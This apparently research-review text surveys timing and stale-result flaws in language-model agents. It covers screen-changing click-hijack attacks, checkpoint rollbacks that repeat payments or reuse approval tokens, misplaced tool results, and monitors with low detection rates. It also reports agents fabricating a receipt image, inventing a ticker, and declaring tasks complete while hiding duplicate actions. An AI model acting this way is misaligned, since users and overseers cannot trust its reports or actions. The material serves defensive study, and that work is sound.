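*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws in language-model agents. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 of the 97 simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, leaving out prompt-injection tasks and those with only one tool call. Lilienthal and Hong labeled a task vulnerable if one call in its reference solution read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. They found this in 56 tasks, so the pattern seems to be normal in multi-step work. The experiments counted opportunities for a fault and did not change the data while an agent was working.

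Lilienthal and Hong then tried to find the vulnerable sequences automatically. They used GPT-4o to classify every ordered pair of tools, based on the tools' descriptions, by whether calling one after the other could create a flaw. A monitor tracked the agent's calls and stopped the agent before it completed a flagged pair. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned itself.

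Detection was weak because the monitor relied on tool descriptions alone, while the people labeling the tasks also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. Suppose one tool reads a bank balance and another sends a payment. The payment depends on the balance if the user asks the agent to pay the rent only if the balance is above $2,000, but not if the user asks for the balance and also wants the rent paid regardless. The agent may call the same tools in the same order both times, so any fixed label for the pair will be wrong in one case.

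Lilienthal and Hong also combined vulnerable pairs of tools into single "fused" tools. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. They call this atomic, but a fused tool still makes two calls, and a colleague could post a message between them. Fusing also presumably works only when a fixed rule can turn the first tool's output into the second tool's input.

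A third defense, rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans, reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. With all three defenses together, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66 tasks. It may include only runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, which is 12% of 66. Either way, the improvement is about three tasks.

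Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two about TOCTOU flaws. One was Lilienthal and Hong's, and the other was a follow-up on web-browsing agents.

### Pages that change before the click

A browser agent looks at a page, spends several seconds deciding what to do, and then clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent has decided to click, so the click lands on the advertisement.

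The study tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built to change on a schedule, and on five real websites. Some changes moved or covered things on the page. Others altered a value, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600. The rest made something expire, such as a one-time password.

Seven of the agents failed all 14 cases. The other three handled the five layout changes correctly but failed the other nine cases. The results differ because the seven click on screen coordinates, where a different button can later appear, much as a different file can later appear at the same path. The other three select the button itself, so if it disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. Selecting the right button still doesn't help if the price beside it has changed.

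These results show that agents miss such changes, but not how often pages change between when an agent reads them and when it uses what it read. Some of the real-world cases are also judged strictly. An agent asked for Apple's share price fails if the quote updates before it answers, and a person reading the price aloud could fail the same way.

The defense that Jiang and colleagues propose is called pre-execution validation:

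1. When the agent looks at the page, the harness starts recording changes to the page's structure, text and layout.
2. The model decides what to click while the recording continues.
3. Just before the click, the harness checks the record.
4. If nothing relevant has changed, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness cancels it and alerts the user.

They added this to one of the agents that had failed every case and ran each case ten times. It prevented every failure and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Warning the model in the system prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference, which makes sense because the model still can't look at the page between deciding and clicking.

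This isn't atomic either. About 0.13 seconds remain between the final check and the click, and browsers have no general way to freeze a page during that time. Jiang and colleagues work out the best odds for an attacker who has to guess when this window will occur. If the model's planning time is equally likely to be anything from $a$ to $b$ seconds, and the window lasts $w$ seconds, then the highest possible chance of success is

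$$p_{\max} = \frac{w}{b-a} \quad \text{when } w < b-a$$

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that comes to 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded twice in 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds, and three times in 1,000 when it changed at a random time. Those odds are low for one visit, but if thousands of agents visited a malicious page, the attack would still succeed against a few of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the window by letting an agent attach a condition to a click and carrying out the click only if the condition still holds.

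The defense can also stop the agent because of a harmless change, such as a refreshed advertisement. None of the experiments measured how often this would happen in ordinary browsing.

### Accidents, attacks and newer models

The timing of accidental changes usually doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, so halving a short gap between when the agent looks and when it uses the result roughly halves the risk. An attacker can wait until the agent has looked and then make a change, so a gap of a few seconds may be as useful to them as a gap of a minute. They can also choose a change that the agent's safeguards don't detect.

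In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) tested such attacks on agents that control a desktop through screenshots. With Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds over ten tasks. In the attacks, a malicious program changed the screen one second after the screenshot. The table shows how often the attacker captured the agent's click, in 45 trials per model for each attack.

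| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning covers the whole screen | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| An invisible layer on the web page intercepts the click | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Newer models are not clearly safer. GPT-4o is about two years older than the other two, but no model did best against all three attacks. Qwen's 0% came from clicking slightly below where Claude tended to click, which is where Xu had positioned the hidden window, and not from caution. Better reasoning is unlikely to solve this problem, because the model makes a sensible choice based on its screenshot and the change comes later. A faster model would help by shortening the time between the screenshot and the click.

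Xu's defense takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first. It caught all but one of the visible changes, and the one it missed had already disappeared from the screen. It caught almost none of the invisible changes, because the two screenshots looked the same. A harness would have to inspect the page's code as well as its appearance to catch those.

These attacks require a malicious program already running on the user's computer. Such a program could do plenty of harm without an agent, but the agent may have permissions that the program lacks. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a different paper with the same title as Lilienthal and Hong's, applies this idea to Android phones, where an app without dangerous permissions can use a more privileged agent to act for it.

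### When the gap lasts minutes or hours

A background job can stretch the gap so far that even accidental changes become likely. If changes occur at random, on average once every $m$ minutes, the chance of at least one during a gap of $t$ minutes is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/m}$$

If other people change the code once every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one change is 0.3% in a 1.7-second gap, 33% during a four-minute test run and 99.8% over an hour.

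The agent's own edits, as in the example of the two test runs, make a change even more likely. But those edits are in the transcript, so the model has a chance to notice the problem, at least until compaction.

Long gaps also make it harder to recheck a result just before acting on it. A new screenshot takes a fraction of a second, but repeating run A takes another four minutes, and the code could change again in that time. It would be quicker to compare the current code with the version that run A tested, but the harness can do this only if it recorded that version.

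*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) tested a similar check on agents that save notes for later sessions. In the paper's example, an agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and saves it. The number later passes to someone else. When the user asks for another payment, the agent relies on its note and pays a stranger.

The agents attempted each task six times, and in the main test the underlying database changed without notice after the third attempt. Agents that reused their notes fell from 83% correct to 18% after the change, and acted on the wrong target 143 times. Agents without notes got 69% right after the change and acted on the wrong target once.

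Ren and Zhang then stored each note with the facts it depended on and a way to look them up again. Agents that repeated these lookups before using a note got 71% right after the change and acted on the wrong target only once. In 3,271 opportunities, the lookups never rejected a note because of an irrelevant change. But the researchers had designed these lookups for particular kinds of task. When a model wrote the lookups, accuracy was 69%. The database changed only between attempts, so the experiment didn't test changes that came after a lookup but before the payment.

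A harness also needs a rule for which changes matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares checking whether anything has changed, whether anything the agent read has changed, and whether the condition behind the decision still holds. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in a document that the tests never load, the first check would reject run A's pass, but the second would accept it. If the correction is to a comment in the code under test, both would reject the pass. Whether the condition still holds is the most useful thing to know, but the condition here is that the current code passes its tests, and the only sure way to find out is to run them.

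A system that checks for stale reads only when an agent tries to write can also miss agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports 900 sessions with GPT-4o, some of them in such a system. In three of 100 sessions of one kind, an agent read the first version of a support ticket and passed its decision to another agent while a second version was on its way. The system never checked the decision because the first agent had written nothing. It would miss a test runner for the same reason, since a test runner only reads the code and reports an outcome.

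Models may not reliably judge for themselves when a result is too old. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models conversations in which some time had passed since the last tool call, and compared their decisions about calling the tool again with people's preferences. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, no model scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they partly judged age by the number of messages. The number of messages is a poor guide to age in background work, where an hour can pass between two messages. The models tested included GPT-4o and o3, so current ones may do better.

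### Rolling back the agent but not the world

Many frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier state after an error. This restores the agent's memory, and sometimes its files, but it can't take back a payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a dishonest payee named Bob could exploit this:

1. The agent sends Bob $500 with a new random reference number, which the bank uses to recognize repeated requests.
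2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
3. The framework restores a checkpoint from just before the payment.
4. The agent pays again, but the model generates a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

In the experiment, all ten runs restored from the checkpoint made the payment twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. Zheng and colleagues used a simulated bank and placed the checkpoint at the worst possible moment, so the result shows that the fault is easy to reproduce but gives little evidence of how common it is. They also found reports of repeated tool calls or related faults in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

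Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose an employee gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, has the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent still has the single-use approval token and no memory of using it, so the employee can tell it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

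Zheng and colleagues propose a defense called ACRFence, which would record the agent's irreversible actions in a log outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same thing as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded result without repeating the action. If it differed, ACRFence would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this yet, and the second model could make mistakes, because it would have to treat a call as the same when only the reference number had changed but as different when the recipient had.

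Rollback can also make a test result stale. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Hermes, a general-purpose agent. The agent removed malware from some code, scanned the clean version and recorded a pass. The user then restored the files from before the cleanup, but the agent kept the scan result and released the infected version as verified. A simple version counter might not prevent this, because if the rollback also reset the counter, the next edit could get a number that the harness had already used for different code.

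Wu and colleagues also restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs, using DeepSeek-v4 in five frameworks. In 11% of the runs, the restored agent depended on something outside it that had since changed. In 28%, parts of the agent's saved state contradicted each other. All of these cases came from Hermes and Cline, a coding agent, both of which can restore files without restoring the matching conversation. In only 2.3% of runs, the agent had lost its record of an outside effect, such as a sent message. That figure would probably be higher for agents that pay invoices or send email, because most of the test tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments.

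Recovery can go wrong whether the agent saves its checkpoint before or after acting. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, because it could repeat a completed action, and in 93 when it recorded the action first, because it could skip one it had never taken. A more reliable approach needs support from the outside service. For a payment, the harness could save a reference number before the first attempt and send the same number after every restore, so that the bank can recognize a repeated request.

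## How do models act on late or misplaced results?

A late or misplaced result does harm only if the model acts on it. Four benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models do this, and each creates the problem differently. ReplayBench (Zhi et al., 2026) gives an agent a correct result that belongs to another task or an earlier state. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) delays results but labels them correctly. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou et al., 2026) holds back reports from helper agents until the main agent's work has moved on. LIMBO, the benchmark in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), tests actions that take effect after the agent has received an error about them.

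| Benchmark | What reaches the agent | What only this benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| ReplayBench | A correct result from the wrong task or state | At which stage a misplaced result turns into harm, and whether checks outside the model stop it |
| AsyncTool | A late result with the right task ID and call | Whether an agent can use the waiting time for other tasks without mixing them up |
| Async-RBench | A helper's report that may be stale, repeated or incomplete | Whether an agent keeps its valid work while fixing what the report affects |
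| LIMBO | A timeout or error, while the action may still succeed | Whether an agent can avoid repeating an action whose outcome it doesn't know |

### A correct result in the wrong task

Zhi and colleagues define misbinding with a function $\mathcal{B}(r, C)$. Here $r$ is a tool result and $C$ is the context in which an agent uses it, meaning the task, the state of outside systems and the point the run has reached. The function equals 1 if the result is valid in that context and 0 if it isn't. A result $r_s$ that a tool produced in context $C_s$ is misbound in another context $C_t$ if

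$$\mathcal{B}(r_s, C_s) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{B}(r_s, C_t) = 0$$

One of the email tests works like this:

1. An agent working on task A checks attachment A. The tool returns an approval that includes the object ID "attachment-A".
2. The test harness saves this result without changing it.
3. In task B, a user asks an agent to verify attachment B and then act on the verified attachment.
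4. The agent calls the verification tool for attachment B, and the harness shows it the approval for attachment A.
5. The agent decides what to send. A separate program then reads the saved records and counts an error if attachment A went out.

ReplayBench's four types of failure match four of the five kinds in the earlier classification. The missing kind is text attributed to the wrong author.

- **Cross-task:** the result is about a different object, as in the email test.
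- **Stale context:** the result is about the right object, but something has changed, such as a manager revoking the approval.
- **Duplicate effect:** the agent has already acted on the result, and a second copy leads it to act again.
- **Out of order:** a result arrives at the wrong point in the workflow, such as an approval that reappears after a cancellation.

Each old result can come back by one of three routes: a database that a recovery program reads, a message queue, or a saved session that the agent resumes. Zhi and colleagues wrote their own simple versions of these routes, so an error isn't evidence of a fault in any particular product.

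They also record which of four stages each failure reaches: delivery, when the result becomes visible to the agent; the model requesting a wrong action; the harness accepting it; and the action leaving a lasting error in the simulated email account, file store or other system. By comparison, Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* counted opportunities for a stale read but did not test whether agents acted on one.

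### How often models made the mistake

The main experiment tested the cross-task type with eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios, such as email, banking and security. It ran ten trials in each of the 168 resulting settings. On average, 64.9% of trials ended in a lasting error, and in 64 settings all ten trials did.

| Model | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.7% |
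| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% |

The choice of model explained about 74% of the variation between settings, the scenario 6% and the framework less than 1%. The misplaced result nearly always reached the agent, and the harness usually accepted whatever the agent requested next, so the outcome depended on the model's decision. The framework could still matter in a particular case. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on the email task, no trials failed in LlamaIndex, but all failed in OpenAI's framework.

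None of the three frameworks, as tested, checked whether a result belonged to the current task. They all left that decision to the model in much the same way, so the small effect of the framework doesn't mean that harnesses are unimportant.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate for any one setting. When Zhi and colleagues ran 30 trials in four of the settings, GPT-5.5's measured error rate rose from 80% to 93% on email and from 70% to 87% on file sharing. Qwen3.8-Max's rose from 0% to 7% on file sharing. The extra trials did not change which models did badly and which one did well.

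The wording of the task is a bigger problem. The instruction in the email test says that if the verification tool is still running but an approved object is already visible, "you may act now using that object_id." An agent that sends attachment A is arguably doing what the user allowed. The comparison that includes this instruction reuses runs from the main experiment, so that experiment apparently used the same wording, at least for email. The agent gets no direct order to take the wrong action, as Zhi and colleagues correctly note, but the permission makes the mistake much easier. A model that makes it in nearly every trial here might make it far less often under an ordinary instruction.

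Zhi and colleagues also describe clean trials, in which no old result appears, but don't report how the agents did in them, so some of the wrong actions could be ordinary mistakes. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents chose the right tool but applied it to the wrong entity 24–26% of the time. Without results from the clean trials, a low error rate is also harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 almost never acted on the wrong object, but the published rates don't show whether it completed the right task or just declined to act.

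### Why the average for the full benchmark is 98.9%

Zhi and colleagues also report an average error rate of 98.9% "across the full benchmark", but this figure covers only one model, GPT-5.5, in one framework, LlamaIndex, so it doesn't show how often models in general fail. They tested that pair on every combination of the 19 scenarios, four failure types and three routes, for a total of 228 settings.

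The failure rate averaged 95.4% in the 57 cross-task settings, and every trial failed in the other 171. Those 171 settings cover three types and make up three quarters of the total, so they pull the overall average close to 100%. This average shows that GPT-5.5 fails in many kinds of task, but not how often models such as Claude Opus 5 fail.

Zhi and colleagues found that the other three failure types are hard for most models. They tested each type on file sharing with all eight models in all three frameworks, for 24 combinations per type. Every trial failed in 22 combinations for stale results, 21 for duplicates and 21 for results out of order. Qwen3.8-Max never shared the wrong file in the cross-task test, but it failed every trial of the other three types. Only two combinations passed any stale-result trials, so even Claude Opus 5 must have failed every such trial in at least one framework.

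In a cross-task failure, the model can compare the name in the result with the name in the request. When an old approval is for the right file, the names match, and the approval doesn't show that someone has revoked it. The agent could check again before acting, but it has little reason to if nothing in the transcript suggests a change. Error rates of 100% therefore reflect the missing state version at least as much as the models' judgment.

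### Do visible labels help?

Zhi and colleagues tested several cues with GPT-5.5 in LlamaIndex. In one experiment on file sharing, they labeled the old result with its age, an epoch and a state version, then either showed these fields to the model or removed them.

When the result was fresh or moderately old, the agent made the mistake in every trial, with or without the fields. When the result was very old, showing the fields reduced the error rate from 100% to 60%. In the six trials that still failed, the agent acted on a result whose age field contained "high_stale".

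This is weak evidence that the fields help. With ten trials in each condition, a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time even if the fields had no effect. The results were also about the wrong file, whatever their age, so a label marking one as fresh gave the agent no reason to reject it. A fairer test of a state version would use a result about the right file and show the agent both the old and current version numbers.

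Explicitly warning the agent that the earlier authorization had been revoked worked better, cutting the error rate from 100% to 20%, a drop too large to plausibly be chance. A general change in the file's state had no effect. In one trial, the changed state was visible to the model, which still shared the wrong file. The revocation notice seems to help because it gives the model the conclusion, while a changed state leaves the model to work out whether the change matters. A harness can send such a notice only if it can identify which results the change affects.

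Cheng and colleagues found that agents without a good sense of elapsed time sometimes rely on old context when they should check again, and sometimes check again needlessly. ReplayBench's main error rate counts only the first mistake, so an agent that rejected every old result would get a perfect score on that measure.

The source of the old result mattered in some scenarios. In the email tests, GPT-5.5 always rejected a result from a calendar check but usually accepted one from another attachment check. In the file-sharing tests, it even accepted an approval from a task about verifying a payee. How similar the two objects' names were had no clear effect, so confusion between similar names is probably not the main cause.

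### Resisting prompt injection isn't enough

Zhi and colleagues compared misplaced results with prompt injection. For the injection, they kept the same approval for the wrong object and added a field telling the agent to ignore the user's task and act on that object immediately. The table shows error rates for email and file sharing in LlamaIndex.

| Model | Email, result unchanged | Email, with injection | Files, result unchanged | Files, with injection |
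|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, adding an attack eliminated the errors. In the example that Zhi and colleagues examine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected the injected instruction, called the right attachment's verification tool again and sent nothing. Without the injection, it called that tool once and then sent the wrong attachment. The approval was present both times, so the suspicious instruction seems to have led the model to discount the whole result.

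This suggests that training models to spot malicious text won't teach them to spot a correct result in the wrong place. A developer who tests an agent only with prompt injection could conclude that it handles tool output safely and miss this failure.

### Three checks outside the model

Zhi and colleagues then moved the decision out of the model and into the tool gateway, the part of the harness that delivers results and carries out actions. They tested three checks:

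- **Call-ID binding** delivers a result only if its call ID matches the call that the current task is waiting for.
- **One-shot tickets** let the model see the result, but each action that changes something needs an unused ticket from the current session.
- **State epochs** give each result the current version of the object it describes. The version rises when someone revokes an approval, completes an action or cancels one, and the gateway rejects any action based on an older version.

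All three reduced lasting errors to zero in every test.

| Check | Misplaced result reached the model | Model requested the wrong action | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70–100% | 70–100% |
| Call-ID binding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One-shot tickets | 100% | 90–100% | 0% |
| State epochs | 100% | 80–100% | 0% |

Tickets and epochs didn't improve the model's decisions. The model still requested the wrong action in nearly every trial, and the gateway blocked it. Blocking the action protects the file store, but the misplaced result stays in the transcript, where it could affect a later answer that reaches the user without going through the gateway.

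To make sure that the checks didn't simply stop all work, Zhi and colleagues turned off the replay and let the agent get a new result. The agent completed the legitimate action every time. A simpler check that compared only object IDs stopped cross-task errors but not the other three types, in which the old result is about the right object.

The experiment was small. It used one model, one framework and two scenarios, with ten trials per setting, and on email it tested only the cross-task type. The number of trials matters less than usual, because code that compares two IDs should give the same answer each time. The range of faults is a more important limit, because the misplaced result in every test came from an earlier call. Its call ID was therefore wrong even when the real problem was that the result was stale.

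Replay doesn't test the case of run A from the earlier example, where the agent starts the tests on version 1, edits the code, and then receives A's pass on the original call, which is still pending. This is perhaps the most ordinary way for a background result to become stale. Call-ID binding would accept the result because it answers the right call. A one-shot ticket would probably accept it too, since the session is correct and the ticket is unused.

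State epochs could catch it, but only if the harness recorded the version when the tests started, not when the result arrived. The harness would also have to treat the result as dependent on every file the tests had loaded, which is harder than tracking a single document's approval status.

A call-ID check in the harness can also miss a routing fault that occurs elsewhere. In CVE-2026-25536, the server sent Alice's result as the reply to Bob's request, so Bob's harness would have matched it to a pending call.

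It is also unclear why state epochs stopped the cross-task errors, since an approval for the wrong file can still be up to date. In the one result that Zhi and colleagues reproduce, the epoch's name includes what looks like a label for the source task, so the epoch may have partly worked as a task ID. A plain version number might not work as well.

### Acting before the result arrives

Shi and colleagues test whether an agent can wait, which ReplayBench doesn't, by giving the agent two or three unrelated tasks at once. They built 712 of these sets from 358 tasks, such as managing files, booking travel and trading shares. The agent makes one call per turn. It first gets a message that the function is still running, and the result arrives after a later turn, labeled with the task ID, the function's name and its inputs.

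In one example, an agent has to look up the ticker symbol of a company called Alpha Tech, check the price and buy shares. It also has to create a folder. A good agent requests the symbol, works on the folder while it waits, and uses the symbol "ALPH" when it arrives. In a failed run, the agent didn't wait for the symbol, but made up "ATGL" and requested its price.

Shi and colleagues describe such premature action as typical of weaker models. Two other common errors were using a tool that belonged to a different task and forgetting a task. They don't give counts, so we can't tell exactly how much each error contributed. All of these errors can occur even when results are correctly labeled. For example, the agent that invented a ticker acted before it had a result, and it would have received a correctly labeled one if it had waited.

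GPT-4.1 did best of the 19 models, completing every task in a set 38.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 32.4% of the time, GPT-5 31.3% and the smallest Llama model 1.3%. These models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably score higher.

The low scores come partly from the scoring rule, which gives no credit unless every task in a set succeeds. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks. If it had the same chance of success on each task and the tasks didn't affect one another, it would complete about 36% of the sets, close to its actual score.

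Measuring the effect of delay requires comparing the same tasks with different waiting times. The published example has a delay of one turn, apparently the setting for the main test. The table gives the percentage of sets that four models completed with different delays.

| Delay | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or one turn, at random | 34.6% | 35.3% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
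| One turn | 38.1% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 25.6% |
| One or two turns, at random | 29.5% | 29.4% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| Two turns | 26.4% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 30.8% |

Longer delays generally lowered the scores, but GPT-4.1 did better with a delay of exactly one turn than when some results came back immediately, and Qwen-Max did better with a two-turn delay than with a one-turn delay. Differences of a few points are therefore probably noise.

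Shi and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 42.6% to 32.4% and Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 10.7%. They attribute both drops to going from two tasks to three, but the higher figures are more likely to be scores without delays, because the lower ones are the models' overall scores with delayed results, covering sets of both sizes. Adding a third task did have an effect in the detailed results, where Gemini completed about 42% of the two-task sets and 27% of the three-task sets.

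### Reports that arrive after the work has moved on

In AsyncTool, results stay valid even when they arrive late, but Zeng and colleagues study agents whose situation changes while they wait. A main agent delegates work to several helpers and continues with its own, so a report may describe code or plans that no longer exist. In one example, almost the same as the story of the two test runs, helper A reports that the tests pass, but helper B has since changed the code. The main agent should adapt its fix to the new code and rerun the affected tests, while keeping a third helper's work, which the change didn't affect.

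The benchmark has 200 tasks in eight scenarios. Since real arrival times vary, a controller holds each report until the main agent has reached a chosen point, such as finishing a first draft. If that takes too long, the controller releases the report anyway. Each task has a hidden contract listing what the agent should change, keep, avoid and check again, and what the outcome should be.

The score for a response gives equal weight to the process and the outcome:

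$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

$P$ is the average score on the parts of the process that apply, and $Q$ is the score for the final outcome, both from 0 to 1. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never checked the revised version. The contract prohibited nothing, so only three parts of the process applied and $P$ was 2/3. The final proposal was correct, so $Q$ was 1 and the total was 83.3. A benchmark that scored only the proposal would not have detected the skipped check.

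Zeng and colleagues tested nine models, using each for both the main agent and its helpers, and ran every task three times. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, 19.2. In a separate test, a program that followed a prepared solution scored at least 96, so it was possible to satisfy the contracts.

| Scenario | What the main agent should do | Average score |
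|---|---|---|
| A report arrives twice | Avoid repeating completed work | 8.6 |
| A helper fails | Replace its part and keep the rest | 12.2 |
| A complete report follows a partial one | Finish and check the provisional work | 21.3 |
| An authoritative report arrives late | Correct work based on earlier assumptions | 29.1 |
| Reports conflict | Decide by the evidence, not by arrival order | 31.2 |
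| An old report arrives after newer information | Keep the newer state | 40.2 |
| A report changes the scope | Update everything that depends on it | 57.5 |
| An important report is slow | Decide whether to wait, cancel or reassign | 60.7 |

The score of 8.6 for duplicates probably overstates the problem. The main agent gets zero if it finishes before the report arrives, so an agent that finishes before a second copy arrives gets the same score as one that did everything twice, even though it repeated nothing. The scenarios also use different tasks, so the averages don't prove that duplicates are harder to handle than stale reports.

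Zeng and colleagues compared asynchronous delivery with batched delivery, in which the main agent receives all the reports together after every helper has stopped. Average task success was 29.7% with batches and 26.0% when the reports arrived one at a time. All nine models did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and eight used more tokens. The helpers ran separately under each method and may have produced different work, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Chance is a less likely explanation because the gap went the same way for every model.

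Three of the failed runs resemble the premature actions in AsyncTool. In one, the main agent gave its final answer before a helper had delivered a set of plans, and ending the run cancelled that helper. In the other two, both on a database recovery task, the agents opened the database before any report had arrived, then reconstructed records by guessing. The same models solved the task in batched runs by decoding the original log first.

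A sample of 106 runs shows a wider range of problems. The most common label was unreliable verification, such as a test that printed "FAIL" without reporting a failure to the program that ran it. One agent couldn't find a receipt and fabricated an image of one. The labelled problems appeared after reports arrived asynchronously, but the timing may not have caused them.

Telling agents to rebuild the remaining plan after every report helped only a little. When Zeng and colleagues added this instruction for three models, scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the number of model calls increased by 7.5% to 10.2%. They don't report how often the agents obeyed, so the instruction may have helped so little because the agents ignored it or because their new plans were no better.

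### When an action may already have happened

A timeout doesn't show whether a model's action failed, succeeded or is still in progress. Repeated payments and messages usually come from this uncertainty. Li tested how newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handle it in six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment.

In the simplest case, where an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the action was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra repeated it in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

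Checking fails here because there is nothing to find yet. Suppose an agent asks to send an email and gets a timeout. The email goes out 90 seconds after the request and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the searchable list of sent messages. The agent knows about the 120-second delay, so it waits that long, searches, finds nothing and sends the email again. In Li's experiment, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate.

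Li proves that checking cannot solve this without a known limit on how long an action may take. A failed request looks exactly like one still in progress. An agent that always completes the task must eventually retry the failed request, so it will also retry the slow one if the delay is long enough. The agent can avoid the duplicate by asking a person, but then it hasn't completed the task alone.

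Some agents asked a human operator, especially when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. The strongest models asked in 87% of runs without a search tool, but tended to trust an empty search result when they had one. They duplicated 13% of actions in a service with no record to search, compared with 28% to 31% of other actions that had no built-in protection against duplicates.

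A safety feature raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate for slow actions from 50% to 71%. The feature checked for an earlier success before any retry, and told the model in advance that it would do so. GPT-6 Sol then asked for human help less often, but the automatic check couldn't detect unfinished actions either.

Li also tested cases where the network delivered one request twice. The strongest models produced a duplicate in 74% of those runs, but they saw only a normal success message, so this rate is a poor measure of their judgment. The reliable protection was an idempotency key, a reference number that lets a service recognize a repeated request. When every service accepted one, the duplicate rate across several kinds of fault fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key at first or changed it when they retried.

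The choice of harness made little difference, as in ReplayBench. Three commercial or open-source harnesses and a minimal one produced duplicates in 26% to 30% of runs. Across the eight models Li pooled in the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. A user who read only the final report would usually have no reason to look for a second charge.

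## What can static analysis find before the code runs?

Static analysis examines code without running it, which suits race conditions because a test can pass a thousand times and still miss the one order of events that fails. Good static tools for finding data races between threads find very little in agent workflows. APSIS, an analyzer designed for those workflows, finds many more faults in shared state, but it doesn't check whether a tool result still has the right author or trust label.

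### How race detectors read ordinary code

Checking every order in which two threads could run quickly becomes impractical as the threads get longer. If each thread has $n$ instructions, there are $\binom{2n}{n}$ possible orders. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) calculate in *RacerD* that for two threads of 40 instructions each, checking them all would take more than 3.4 million years at a billion orders per second.

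RacerD, the detector they built at Facebook, avoids this by examining one method (a function that belongs to a class of objects) at a time:

1. It summarizes each method by listing the variables that the method reads or writes, whether it holds a lock at that point, and whether it runs on the program's main thread.
2. It works out which methods may run in parallel. If a developer has marked a class as safe for threads, RacerD assumes that any two of its non-private methods can overlap, and that a method can overlap with itself.
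3. It reports a race if two such methods access the same variable, at least one of them writes to it, and neither a lock nor a shared thread keeps them apart.

The second step is a simple form of may-happen-in-parallel analysis. RacerD also tracks ownership. If a thread has just created an object and hasn't shared it, no other thread can access it, so RacerD reports no race on it.

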